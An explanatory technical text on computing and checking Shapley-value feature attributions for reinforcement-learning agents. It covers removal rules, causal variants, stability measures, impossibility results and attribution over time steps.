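In an agent's environment, the laws of motion link many features. Suppose a vehicle always starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After 5 seconds it has covered 25 metres and is moving at 10 metres per second. If marginal removal keeps the position and draws the speed and time from another moment, the policy's input might describe a vehicle that has covered 25 metres after 1 second and is moving at 2 metres per second. This state is impossible, but the network still outputs an action for it, and that action enters the average.

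The road signs show how much such outputs can matter. The two-clue vehicle only ever sees a right arrow with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles. Marginal removal also creates a right arrow with 2 miles and a left arrow with 10 miles. Let p be the probability that the vehicle turns right at the impossible sign with the right arrow, and r the probability that it turns right at the impossible sign with the left arrow. At the 10-mile junction, the scores for turning right are then

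- direction: (1 + p − r) / 4
- distance: (1 − p + r) / 4.

If the policy follows the arrow when the clues conflict, p = 1 and r = 0, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If it follows the distance, the scores are 0 and 0.5. Two vehicles that behave identically at every real sign can therefore get opposite scores. The difference would matter at a misprinted sign, but it has not affected any turn either vehicle has made.

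Such inputs can also help hide misconduct. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, the regression-based version of SHAP. The attacker trains a model to discriminate on real data but give harmless outputs on the artificial inputs these methods create, so the explanations look harmless too.

Conditional removal avoids impossible states but can credit features the policy ignores. For the accelerating vehicle, position, speed or time alone is enough to identify the moment and therefore the action, so each gets exactly a third of the credit, whether the policy uses all three or only time.

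Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional rule because they consider a change in behaviour uninterpretable if it comes from an undefined state. They also think the main advantage of marginal removal, which is that it gives unused features zero attribution, matters less for neural networks, which tend to use every input to some degree. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) adopt the conditional rule in *ReShap* for similar reasons.

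The conditional distribution also depends on which states the policy visits. Suppose a new version of the two-clue vehicle takes a longer way to the 10-mile junction, past three more signs that point right and show other distances. It still turns right at the 10-mile junction, but it now turns right at four of the five junctions it visits, so the average probability of turning right rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The credit left to share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each clue's score from 0.25 to 0.1. A developer comparing the two versions might wrongly conclude that the new one relies less on this sign.

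Qian and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with three different algorithms and recorded the states they visited. In the extreme case, one agent chose the same action throughout, and its scores were negligible. These scores do not show that the network ignores its inputs, since it might respond to them in states the agent never reached.

### The cost of exact scores and the FastSVERL approximation

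An exact calculation with conditional removal has to average over the states for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. The two-letter version of Mastermind has 8 features and 53 states, so the calculation requires 256 × 53, or about 13,600, terms. The largest version that Beechey and Şimşek studied has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, so a single explanation requires about 2 × 10²² terms.

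Their method, FastSVERL, replaces both sums with neural networks. To explain behaviour, it works as follows.

1. Record the states that the agent visits.
2. Train a network to predict the policy's action probabilities when a random subset of the features is masked. Many states look the same once some features are masked, so the network cannot match each of them. Minimising the squared error leads it to predict their average, which is the conditional characteristic function.
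3. Train another network to output the scores of all features in a state at once. For random subsets C, it minimises the squared difference between v(C) − v(∅) and the sum of the scores in C. The subsets are weighted as in the regression for SHAP.
4. Divide any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the scores add up to the right total.

Explaining outcomes takes a further network, which estimates the return of an agent that lacks some features in one state.

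Beechey and Şimşek compared the networks for outcome explanations with exact values in the two-letter game, and every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That means a typical error of up to 0.1, which could change the order of features with similar scores. Errors also accumulate, since the scores were less accurate when they relied on an estimated characteristic function.

The amount of training needed grew with the number of states, but hardly at all with the number of features when the number of states was fixed. In three larger games with 24 to 36 features, the network for the characteristic function needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the network for the scores needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. Nobody can compute exact scores for these games, so it is unclear how accurate the results are. A low training loss for the score network only shows that it agrees with the characteristic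 function network.

The approximation also has to adapt as the policy changes. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent, the error rose sharply as the agent improved, unless they updated the networks at least 10 times for each policy update. Data from earlier versions of the agent gave less accurate explanations than fresh data, even after reweighting. One variant replaces the network for the characteristic function with a single randomly drawn matching state. This halved the training time in the two-letter game and was as accurate as training on exact values.

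### Adding a causal graph

Marginal removal ignores the links between features, and conditional removal treats them as running in both directions. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, changing X₁ changes X₂, but changing X₂ does not change X₁. Causal Shapley values account for this by defining v(C) as the average output after an intervention that sets the features in C to their observed values, which can change their effects but not their causes. For f = X₁, this gives X₁ all the credit if X₂ is the copy, and splits the credit equally if X₁ is the copy.

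*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two methods on a robot arm that had learned to move a lever. The policy's eight inputs included the arm's joint angles and the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever, which contain much of the same information. KernelSHAP, with marginal removal, gave more credit to the distances. Causal Shapley values generally gave more to the joint angles, which Remman and colleagues placed earlier in the causal order. They consider the causal result closer to human intuition because the policy controls the joints.

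The causal scores were not always more intuitive. When the arm grasped the lever, the lever's angle had the lowest causal score overall, although the arm needs to know where the lever is. Remman and colleagues suspect the method passed some credit to features earlier in the order. The software also forced them to include links they knew or suspected to be false, such as an effect of the target angle on the joints.

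*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. It fixes the value passed along one arrow at a time and leaves the other arrows alone. It averages over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows.

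In Sun and colleagues' example, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus an independent uniform amount from the same range, and the output is the larger of the two, which is always X₂. The input to explain is (1, 2), so half of X₂'s value comes from X₁. Causal Shapley values give X₁ 3/4 and X₂ 5/4, while DAG-SHAP gives them 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence for their method, because X₁ also acts through X₂. But they set the output to 0 when neither feature is known, although its average is 1. With a baseline of 1, causal Shapley values give X₁ 1/4 and X₂ 3/4, and DAG-SHAP gives each 1/2. DAG-SHAP still credits X₁ for its effect through X₂, but whether X₁ gets more than X₂ depends on the baseline.

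On census data, DAG-SHAP's mean absolute error relative to a benchmark was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values and 0.29 for marginal removal. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting features into one copy per arrow. That method assumes credit should follow arrows, so the result is little evidence of whether users need this kind of score.

All of these methods need a causal graph, which Chen and colleagues say is unknown in the vast majority of applications. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data, but any mistakes in it carry over to the scores. Engineers often know the physics of an agent's environment, so they may be better placed to draw a graph. But position and speed influence each other over time, so a graph without loops would need a copy of each feature for every step. Sun and colleagues leave such settings to future work.

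### How to check the choice

An explanation should specify its reference data and removal rule, both of which are on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist. For an agent, this means the policy version, the episodes, and the rule for combining values from those episodes with the state to be explained. Remman and colleagues, for example, ran the trained arm for 15 test episodes, set aside those with the events they wanted to explain, and used the rest as reference data.

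The reference data determine what the scores compare the decision with. Chen and colleagues note that comparing an older man's predicted mortality with that of other older men answers a different question from comparing it with that of the whole population. Similarly, if the reference data come from motorway driving, a vehicle's braking at a junction will look unusual, and most of the credit may go to features that show it is at a junction. Data from other junctions are more useful for explaining why it braked at this one.

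The next step is to recompute the scores with another rule or another set of reference data. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both calculations explain the same output, use the same features and have a small sampling error. Otherwise the scores might differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of rule.

If the ranking changes, the features probably carry overlapping information, as the arrow and the distance do. For the direction-only vehicle at the 10-mile junction, marginal removal gives the arrow a score of 0.5 and the distance 0, while conditional removal gives each 0.25. The total is 0.5 under both rules, so an engineer can report that the sign as a whole contributed 0.5 to the probability of turning right. To find out which clue the policy uses, the engineer can show it a sign on which the arrow and the distance conflict.

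## Checking whether the scores survive noise and nonlinearity

Even with a fixed removal rule and reference data, scores can differ between repeated calculations or between two almost identical states. More computation removes the differences caused by the estimator, but not those caused by the policy.

### Three causes of unstable scores

Random sampling inside the estimator is one cause of noise in the scores. Suppose SHAP draws random feature orders to estimate the scores for x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), which are both 1/2. In each order, x₁ gets either 1 or 0 with equal probability. After N orders, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. LIME generates new perturbed copies of the input on every call, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it as unstable by design.

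Another cause is noise in the input. A distance sensor might read 10.0 metres and then 10.1 even though nothing has moved. If the model is linear and its coefficient for distance is 3, the SHAP score changes by 0.3. Each score is correct for its own reading, and the change is proportional to the noise.

The remaining cause is a model whose output bends sharply, so that a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the scores. A one-feature function shows how far this can go:

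f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of x, so its plot from 0 to 10 looks like a straight line. But its slope, 1 + 10·cos(100x), falls from a maximum of 11 at x = 0 to a minimum of −9 at x = 0.0314, and it is negative for about 47% of all inputs.

LIME switches features on and off, which does not suit an input that is a single number. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a continuous version that instead adds normally distributed noise to copies of the input and fits a line to the outputs. With enough copies, the fitted slope for this function is 1 + 10·cos(100x)·exp(−(100s)²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

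| Width of the noise, s | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 11 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | −5.07 |
| 0.02 | 2.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At x = 0.0314 the gradient and a wide LIME fit have opposite signs, and both are correct. Raising x by 0.001 lowers the output by about 0.009, while raising it by 0.5 increases the output by about 0.53. If an explanation reports the slope without the width, the reader can't tell whether it describes a small change or a large one.

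Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a general result about functions like this one. They start from all the functions that an observer considers possible and that match the model's output at x. An explanation is informative if the functions that also match the explanation form a less complex set, where complexity means how well a set of functions can fit random labels. The gradient is informative if the observer knows that the model is linear, because only one candidate then remains. It is not informative if the observer knows only that the model stays close to some line, because changing any candidate in a tiny region around x can give it the required gradient without affecting its output elsewhere.

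The same paper shows that SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general, but are informative about shallow ones. An engineer who wants to rely on a few scores therefore needs independent evidence that the policy is simple or smooth near the state in question.

### The jump at a decision boundary

Many agents estimate the value of every action and choose the one with the highest estimate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this policy as a function that is 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest. Its output jumps wherever the best action changes, even if the estimated values change smoothly.

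Suppose a vehicle turns right if the sum of two readings, a and b, exceeds 1, and turns left otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0). At (0.51, 0.50) the vehicle turns right. Neither reading is enough alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. At (0.49, 0.50) the vehicle turns left, so a change of 0.02 in one reading has reduced both scores for turning right to 0. The gradient does not help, since it is 0 on both sides of the boundary.

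Scores for the margin a + b − 1 are much steadier, at 0.51 and 0.50 in the first state and 0.49 and 0.50 in the second. For an agent that compares action values, the margin is the difference between the two highest values, so an engineer can explain this difference and report how close it is to 0.

The jump is not always an error. Some explanations are meant to provide recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different decision. At (0.51, 0.50) a lower reading would change the turn, while at (0.49, 0.50) a higher one would, so the advice has to reverse at the boundary. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods with continuous scores can fail to give correct recourse near a boundary for this reason.

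### Measuring sensitivity

An early measure of instability comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. If φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, the sensitivity at x is

S(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. It is the largest change in the scores per unit change in the input. If arbitrary small changes make no sense, as with categorical features, the maximum can run over nearby examples in the test data instead.

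For f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x), the sensitivity reaches 1,000 for the gradient and 11 for the SHAP score, but is practically 0 for the LIME fit with a width of 0.1. With only one feature, the SHAP score is the output minus its average, so it stays within 0.1 of a straight line despite its sensitivity of 11. Reporting the absolute change in the scores as well as the ratio is therefore useful.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explanation methods by searching for the nearby inputs that made their explanations least stable. On a two-dimensional problem, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the classifier's confidence but greatly changed some explanations. For a photograph of a dog, the search found an almost indistinguishable copy that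 lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map.

They concluded that methods such as LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient methods. Part of the gap may be sampling noise, though. Two LIME runs on the same input give different scores, so a search for the largest ratio of score change to input change can pick up random differences between runs as well as nonlinearity in the model. Doubling a method's scores also doubles the ratio, which makes methods difficult to compare.

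*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) bounds only the instability that comes from the model, since it uses exact Shapley values. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the SHAP scores of two nearby inputs with d features differ by at most 2√d·L times the Euclidean distance between the inputs. That factor is about 5.7L for 8 features and 10.4L for 27. A smooth model therefore guarantees fairly stable SHAP scores, but the guarantee weakens as features are added.

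### A procedure for checking stability

An engineer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

1. Keep the input fixed and repeat the calculation with new random seeds, for example 50 times. The standard deviation of each score measures the estimator's noise. Four times as many samples should roughly halve it.
2. Use enough samples to make this noise small, then perturb the input within its own noise and record the output, the action and the scores for each copy. The copies have to be possible states. In a vehicle that means perturbing the raw sensor readings and recomputing everything that depends on them, or using recorded states close to the original.
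3. Count the copies for which the action changed. For these, compare the scores for the margin.
4. For all other copies, report the average rank correlation with the original scores, the spread of each score, and how often a score changed sign.

Rank correlation compares the order of the features in two explanations. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With five features, swapping either the top two or the bottom two gives 0.9, although only the first swap is likely to matter to a reader. With two features, as on the road sign, the only possible values are 1 and −1, so the spread is more useful.

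Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to decide how far down a feature ranking to trust. They run the explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They define the distance between two features as 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area the two cover. The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. Two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart have a distance of 0.81. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart.

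On four tabular datasets with a random-forest model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% to 100% of the inputs, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 0% to 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores on every run. This only shows that the sampling noise was small, because a method that repeats the same wrong scores is also perfectly k-stable.

The result of the input test should appear next to the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that providers state a region around the input and a tolerance for each feature, so that within the region each feature's score stays within its tolerance of the reported score. A single score can mislead without this information. In one of the paper's models, the SHAP score for a patient's age was positive for some of the 50 most similar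 patients and negative for others, including patients of nearly the same age.

Stable scores can also mislead. In another model, the scores for age rose steadily across the neighbours, yet raising the patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk. Changing age also changes the scores of other features, which the plot for age does not show. Günther and colleagues' card therefore adds the largest and smallest change in the prediction, over all patients in the region, when only age varies. If the two differ widely, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age.

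### SHAP on six control tasks

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested KernelSHAP on trained agents in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They used six simulated control tasks, one of which was to land a spacecraft on the moon, while the other five were to move different kinds of robot forward as fast as possible. The agents observed 8 to 27 features and set 2 to 8 continuous controls at each step.

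The first experiment varied the reference data. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded 10 episodes for each agent and reduced them to between 1 and 100 reference states, either by random sampling or by grouping similar states and using the group centres. Using these sets, they computed scores for 1,000 states and compared them with scores based on 1,000 reference states, repeating each run five times. They measured the error in standard deviations of the agent's actions.

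With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of reference states. For the moon lander, the fitted curve gives an error of 0.23 with 5 states and 0.05 with 100. Using group centres as the reference states gave a lower error, about 0.01 with 100. Computing the scores took minutes to hours, while the grouping took seconds to a few minutes, so it added little to the total time.

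Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that 5 or more reference states are enough, because the error is then smaller than the typical spread of the scores. This may be adequate for a plot of overall trends, but an error only somewhat smaller than the spread can easily change the order of features for a single decision. The comparison also tests less than "reliability" suggests, because it misses any error from impossible states. Both sets of scores are computed by filling in missing features independently of the known ones, so both contain that error.

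The second experiment tested whether features with high scores matter for the agent's success. Engelhardt and colleagues averaged each feature's absolute scores over 1,000 states and all controls, then ran each agent for 100 episodes with one feature replaced by its average value. If high-scoring features matter more, replacing a feature with a higher average score should lead to a lower return, so the correlation between score and return should be close to −1.

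| Task | Features | Correlation between a feature's average score and the return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Moon lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The hopper, a one-legged robot, fell no matter which feature was hidden, so the scores could not be used to tell the features apart. In the other tasks too, the failures that the scores did not predict typically ended in a fall or an unsafe position. Some features with low scores were essential for keeping the robot upright. Hiding several features together often led to a complete collapse, even when hiding each one alone had little effect.

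These results fit the distinction between explaining actions and explaining outcomes. A feature can change the action very little on average and still prevent a rare, irreversible mistake. When Engelhardt and colleagues retrained the hopper without one feature, most of the new agents reached a return of at least about 3,000, compared with 3,660 for the original. The original policy relied on features that other policies mostly didn't need.

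The third part of the study examined scores over time. In the swimmer, the score of one velocity feature repeatedly jumped between positive and negative at the same moments that the action being explained jumped. Seen alone, the score's jumps could look like reversals in the feature's influence. But SHAP scores add up to the action minus its average, so when the action jumps, at least some scores must jump too. An engineer should therefore plot the action above the scores before interpreting a sudden change.

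### When methods disagree

Stability checks compare a method with itself, but people often use several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always did this, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. The interviewees worried less about the exact scores than about whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

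Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement, including rank correlation and the share of top features that two methods have in common. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, text and images. On a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on images divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

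Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or used far more samples than usual. They suspect that disagreement grows with model complexity, and they found it similar or stronger in neural networks compared with logistic regression.

However, methods can also disagree about a simple linear model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient gives 3 and 1, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros give 3 and 10. The gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change in each feature, while integrated gradients measure each feature's contribution relative to the baseline. The results showed a similar split. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but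 the two groups often disagreed.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. A better first step is to write down what change each method measures. If they measure different things, the disagreement may not need to be resolved.

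### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some users read scores as predictions about the model. They conclude, for example, that increasing a feature with a positive score will raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large class of methods and models there is no guarantee that such conclusions are better than guesses. Their theorem has these parts:

- The methods are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference data. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the score of a feature depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
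- The models come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks with standard ReLU units satisfy this. The feature must also vary continuously near the input, and some of the reference data must lie outside this neighbourhood.
- The questions are about how the output responds when one feature changes by up to a chosen amount δ. They include whether the output rises or falls, which matters for recourse, and whether it changes at all, which matters for detecting features the model should ignore.

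Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of any test that uses only the scores add up to at most 1. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of answering correctly when the behaviour is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of answering correctly when the behaviour is absent. A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, so no test that uses only the scores can beat it on both.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave in opposite ways. In an example with one feature, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. One model is f(x) = x/2. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1 to 0.5 at x = 1. SHAP and integrated gradients give the feature a score of 0.5 in both models, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

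The scores are right for a linear model, and a particular trained network may be close to linear near the input, but the theorem shows that the scores alone cannot establish that it is. The theorem does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it that way.

It also does not cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. For f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x), small enough means changes in x much smaller than 0.03.

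To test whether attribution scores are more reliable on ordinary trained models than in the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used the scores to predict how the output would respond when one feature varied by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

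### Querying the model directly

The questions in the theorem are about the output at nearby inputs, so an engineer with access to the model can often answer them by computing these outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version. To find out whether a feature matters, draw n random values of it within δ of the original and check whether the output changes. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and a relevant feature changes it by at least ε somewhere in the range, this test never raises a false alarm and its sensitivity is

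1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.92 after five queries. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries for 10 features. That is feasible for a small policy network but may take a lot of compute for a large model. The engineer also has to know L or assume a value for it.

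No such L exists for an agent that always takes the best action, because its output jumps at the boundary. The engineer can instead query the action values and look for the smallest input change that brings the margin to 0. In the earlier example, at (0.51, 0.50), lowering either reading by a little over 0.01 makes the vehicle turn left. A passenger may find this more useful than two scores of 0.5. However, such queries show only what the policy would do in another state, not where that action would lead.

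### What smoothing and averaging can fix

SmoothGrad and continuous LIME have the same expected result if they use the same normally distributed noise, as Galinkin notes, so the slopes in the table for the sine function apply to both. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sensitivity of both methods. The limit falls as the noise gets wider, rises with the model's steepest gradient, and does not depend on the number of features.

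Smoothing achieves this stability by describing a wider region. With noise of width 0.1, the smoothed slope of the sine function is 1 everywhere. That is the right answer for someone who plans to change x by 0.5, but not for an engineer trying to find out why a controller trembles, because smoothing removes the oscillation that causes the trembling. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly argue that explanations for debugging may need to include the model's unstable features, while explanations meant to help people understand the underlying phenomenon should leave them out.

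For a physical agent, a sensible smoothing width is the noise of its own sensors, because the result is then an average over states that the agent could not tell apart. In the two-reading example, suppose that a has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The probability of turning right is then 0.69 at (0.51, 0.50) and 0.31 at (0.49, 0.50), instead of 1 and 0. The smoothed probabilities show that the decision was close.

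Smoothing the model, and not just its explanation, changes what the agent does. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier methods for certifying explanations relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and often gave overly cautious guarantees. Their certification algorithm works with any attribution method and needs only queries to the model. In their tests on images and text, mild smoothing balanced accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing.

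Averaging scores over the estimator's random seeds reduces its noise but does not address the model's nonlinearity. Averaging over retrained models addresses another source of variation, which affects feature rankings over a whole dataset. When two features are strongly correlated, models trained with different seeds may rely on different ones. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and report that averaging importance scores over at least 25 models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%. Features that carry the same information are then ranked as tied.

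Such an average helps in deciding which sensors to keep in the next version of a vehicle, but it is less useful to the passenger asking about a turn that one particular policy made. If that policy relied on the arrow and the other 24 relied on the distance, most of the average attribution would go to the distance.

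## Attributing a decision to earlier time steps

All the scores so far are for inputs the agent receives when it acts, but an agent with memory can also act on something it saw much earlier. Suppose an agent sees an arrow at step 1 that points left or right with equal probability. It walks down a bare corridor and reaches a junction at step 10, where it must turn the way the arrow pointed. It turns correctly with probability 1 if it saw the arrow and 0.5 if it did not. In the run to be explained, the arrow pointed right and the agent turned right.

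If an engineer scores only the features of the current observation and holds the agent's memory fixed, every feature gets a score of 0. The memory already stores the direction, so the agent turns right whatever the junction looks like.

The engineer can also treat the memory as a feature and replace it with memories from other runs, half of which had a left arrow. This lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5, so the memory scores 0.5. The decision therefore depends on something the agent stored. But a neural network's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, and the score does not show what they represent.

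To find the arrow, the engineer has to treat all ten observations as players and let the network recompute its memory from each altered sequence. The probability is then 1 for every set of observations that includes the arrow and 0.5 for every other set, so the arrow scores 0.5 and the other nine observations score 0.

The choice of replacement value also affects scores here. Methods for sequences often replace a missing value with its average. If the network receives 1 for a right arrow and 0 for a left one, the average is 0.5, a value the network has never received. A network that turns right for any input of 0.5 or more would still turn right with the right arrow removed, so the arrow would score 0.

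### Dividing the history into players

A long history has too many players to calculate Shapley values exactly, and often too many to estimate them by sampling. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni et al., 2023) explains a model that reads 62 clinical variables every hour for 120 hours, which makes 7,440 players if each pair of variable and hour counts as one. Methods for sequences differ mainly in how they merge such pairs.

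TimeSHAP adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a memory as they go. It can score steps, variables, or single cells (one variable at one step). To shorten the sequence, it merges the earliest steps into one player if their combined score is below a tolerance. Its developers applied it to a network that detects bank account takeovers and found that this merging greatly reduced both the computation needed and the variance of the scores.

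Nayebi and colleagues object that the pruning assumes the earliest steps matter least. In the corridor, this assumption would make the method slower but no less accurate. Any group of early steps includes the arrow and scores 0.5, well above the 0.05 tolerance that Nayebi and colleagues used for TimeSHAP, so the method would merge nothing. The pruning is more misleading when early contributions cancel. If one early sign raises the probability of turning right by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3, their combined score is 0, and neither sign appears in the explanation.

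WindowSHAP treats each variable within each time window as one player, because neighbouring steps often carry the same information and Shapley values for single steps then split the credit into many small scores. Suppose the arrow is painted on the wall at ten successive steps and seeing it once is enough. Each sighting gets a Shapley value of 0.05, which is easy to dismiss as noise, and a leave-one-out score of 0. A window that covers all ten gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

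Nayebi and colleagues offer three ways to draw the windows:

- Stationary: all windows have the same length.
- Sliding: a window moves along the sequence, and each position gives a separate calculation with only two players per variable, the steps inside the window and the steps outside it. A step's score is an average over the windows that contain it.
- Dynamic: each variable starts as a single window, and the method halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold until none does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

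In the ten-step corridor, the dynamic version would isolate the arrow after three or four splits. It has the same problem with cancellation as TimeSHAP, because it never splits a window with a score near 0. Nayebi and colleagues see cancellation within a window as an advantage, because it shows that the window is unimportant. That may be right for noise in a heart-rate signal, but not for two signs that contradict each other.

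The WindowSHAP paper tested its method on three networks trained on hospital data, with 50 examples from each. It altered the time points that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the network's error grew. On data from intracranial monitoring, the error grew more than twice as much with WindowSHAP as with KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. On hourly records of patients with brain injuries, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did not differ significantly. On intensive-care data, KernelSHAP did better on one of the two measures, by a negligible margin. Merging every 10 hours of the 120-hour records reduced computing time by 80%.

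WindowSHAP treats every variable separately, so it still divides patterns that involve several variables at once. SequenceSHAP (2024), also called SeqSHAP, scores longer stretches of the sequence but uses the same boundaries for all variables. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) combines groups of variables with stretches of time in four steps.

1. Measure the statistical dependence between every pair of variables in the training data, and group the variables that depend strongly on each other.
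2. For each group, cut the sequence wherever the values before and after a point differ more than chance would explain.
3. Make each combination of a group and a segment a player.
4. Estimate Shapley values from random orders of the players, with each variable's average in place of hidden values.

On data from an electricity transformer, this reduced 672 cells to about 24 players. Kim and Park compared the method with five others on activity recognition, transformer load, heart recordings and stock returns. On all four datasets, deleting the cells it ranked highest increased the model's error more than deleting those ranked highest by any other method. On the transformer data, the method ran 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP on average.

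Kim and Park also built artificial sequences in which they knew which cells determined the output. For each method, they measured the overlap between these cells and the ones it highlighted, as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was low for every method, at 0.403 for GroupSegment-SHAP, 0.324 for SequenceSHAP and below 0.09 for the others. Kim and Park acknowledge that the test may favour GroupSegment-SHAP, their own method, because they constructed the true patterns as combinations of a group and a segment.

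| Method | Players | What it assumes about related steps |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP on the full history | Each variable at each step | Nothing, so related steps split the credit |
| TimeSHAP | Steps, variables or cells, with early steps merged | Early steps can share a score if it is small in total |
| WindowSHAP | Each variable in each window | Neighbouring steps belong together |
| SequenceSHAP | Stretches of the sequence | All variables change at the same moments |
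| GroupSegment-SHAP | Each group of variables in each of its segments | Variables that depended on each other in training belong together |

None of these divisions handles related steps that are far apart. If a second arrow hangs just before the junction and either arrow alone is enough, the two arrows fall in different windows and get 0.25 each.

### How much the boundaries matter

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, found that searching for the right segment boundaries is seldom worth the effort. They compared eight ways of dividing a sequence into segments, on five datasets and with four classifiers. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method for choosing the boundaries did, and segments of equal length did better than most of the alternatives.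 There were exceptions, such as one network on light curves of stars.

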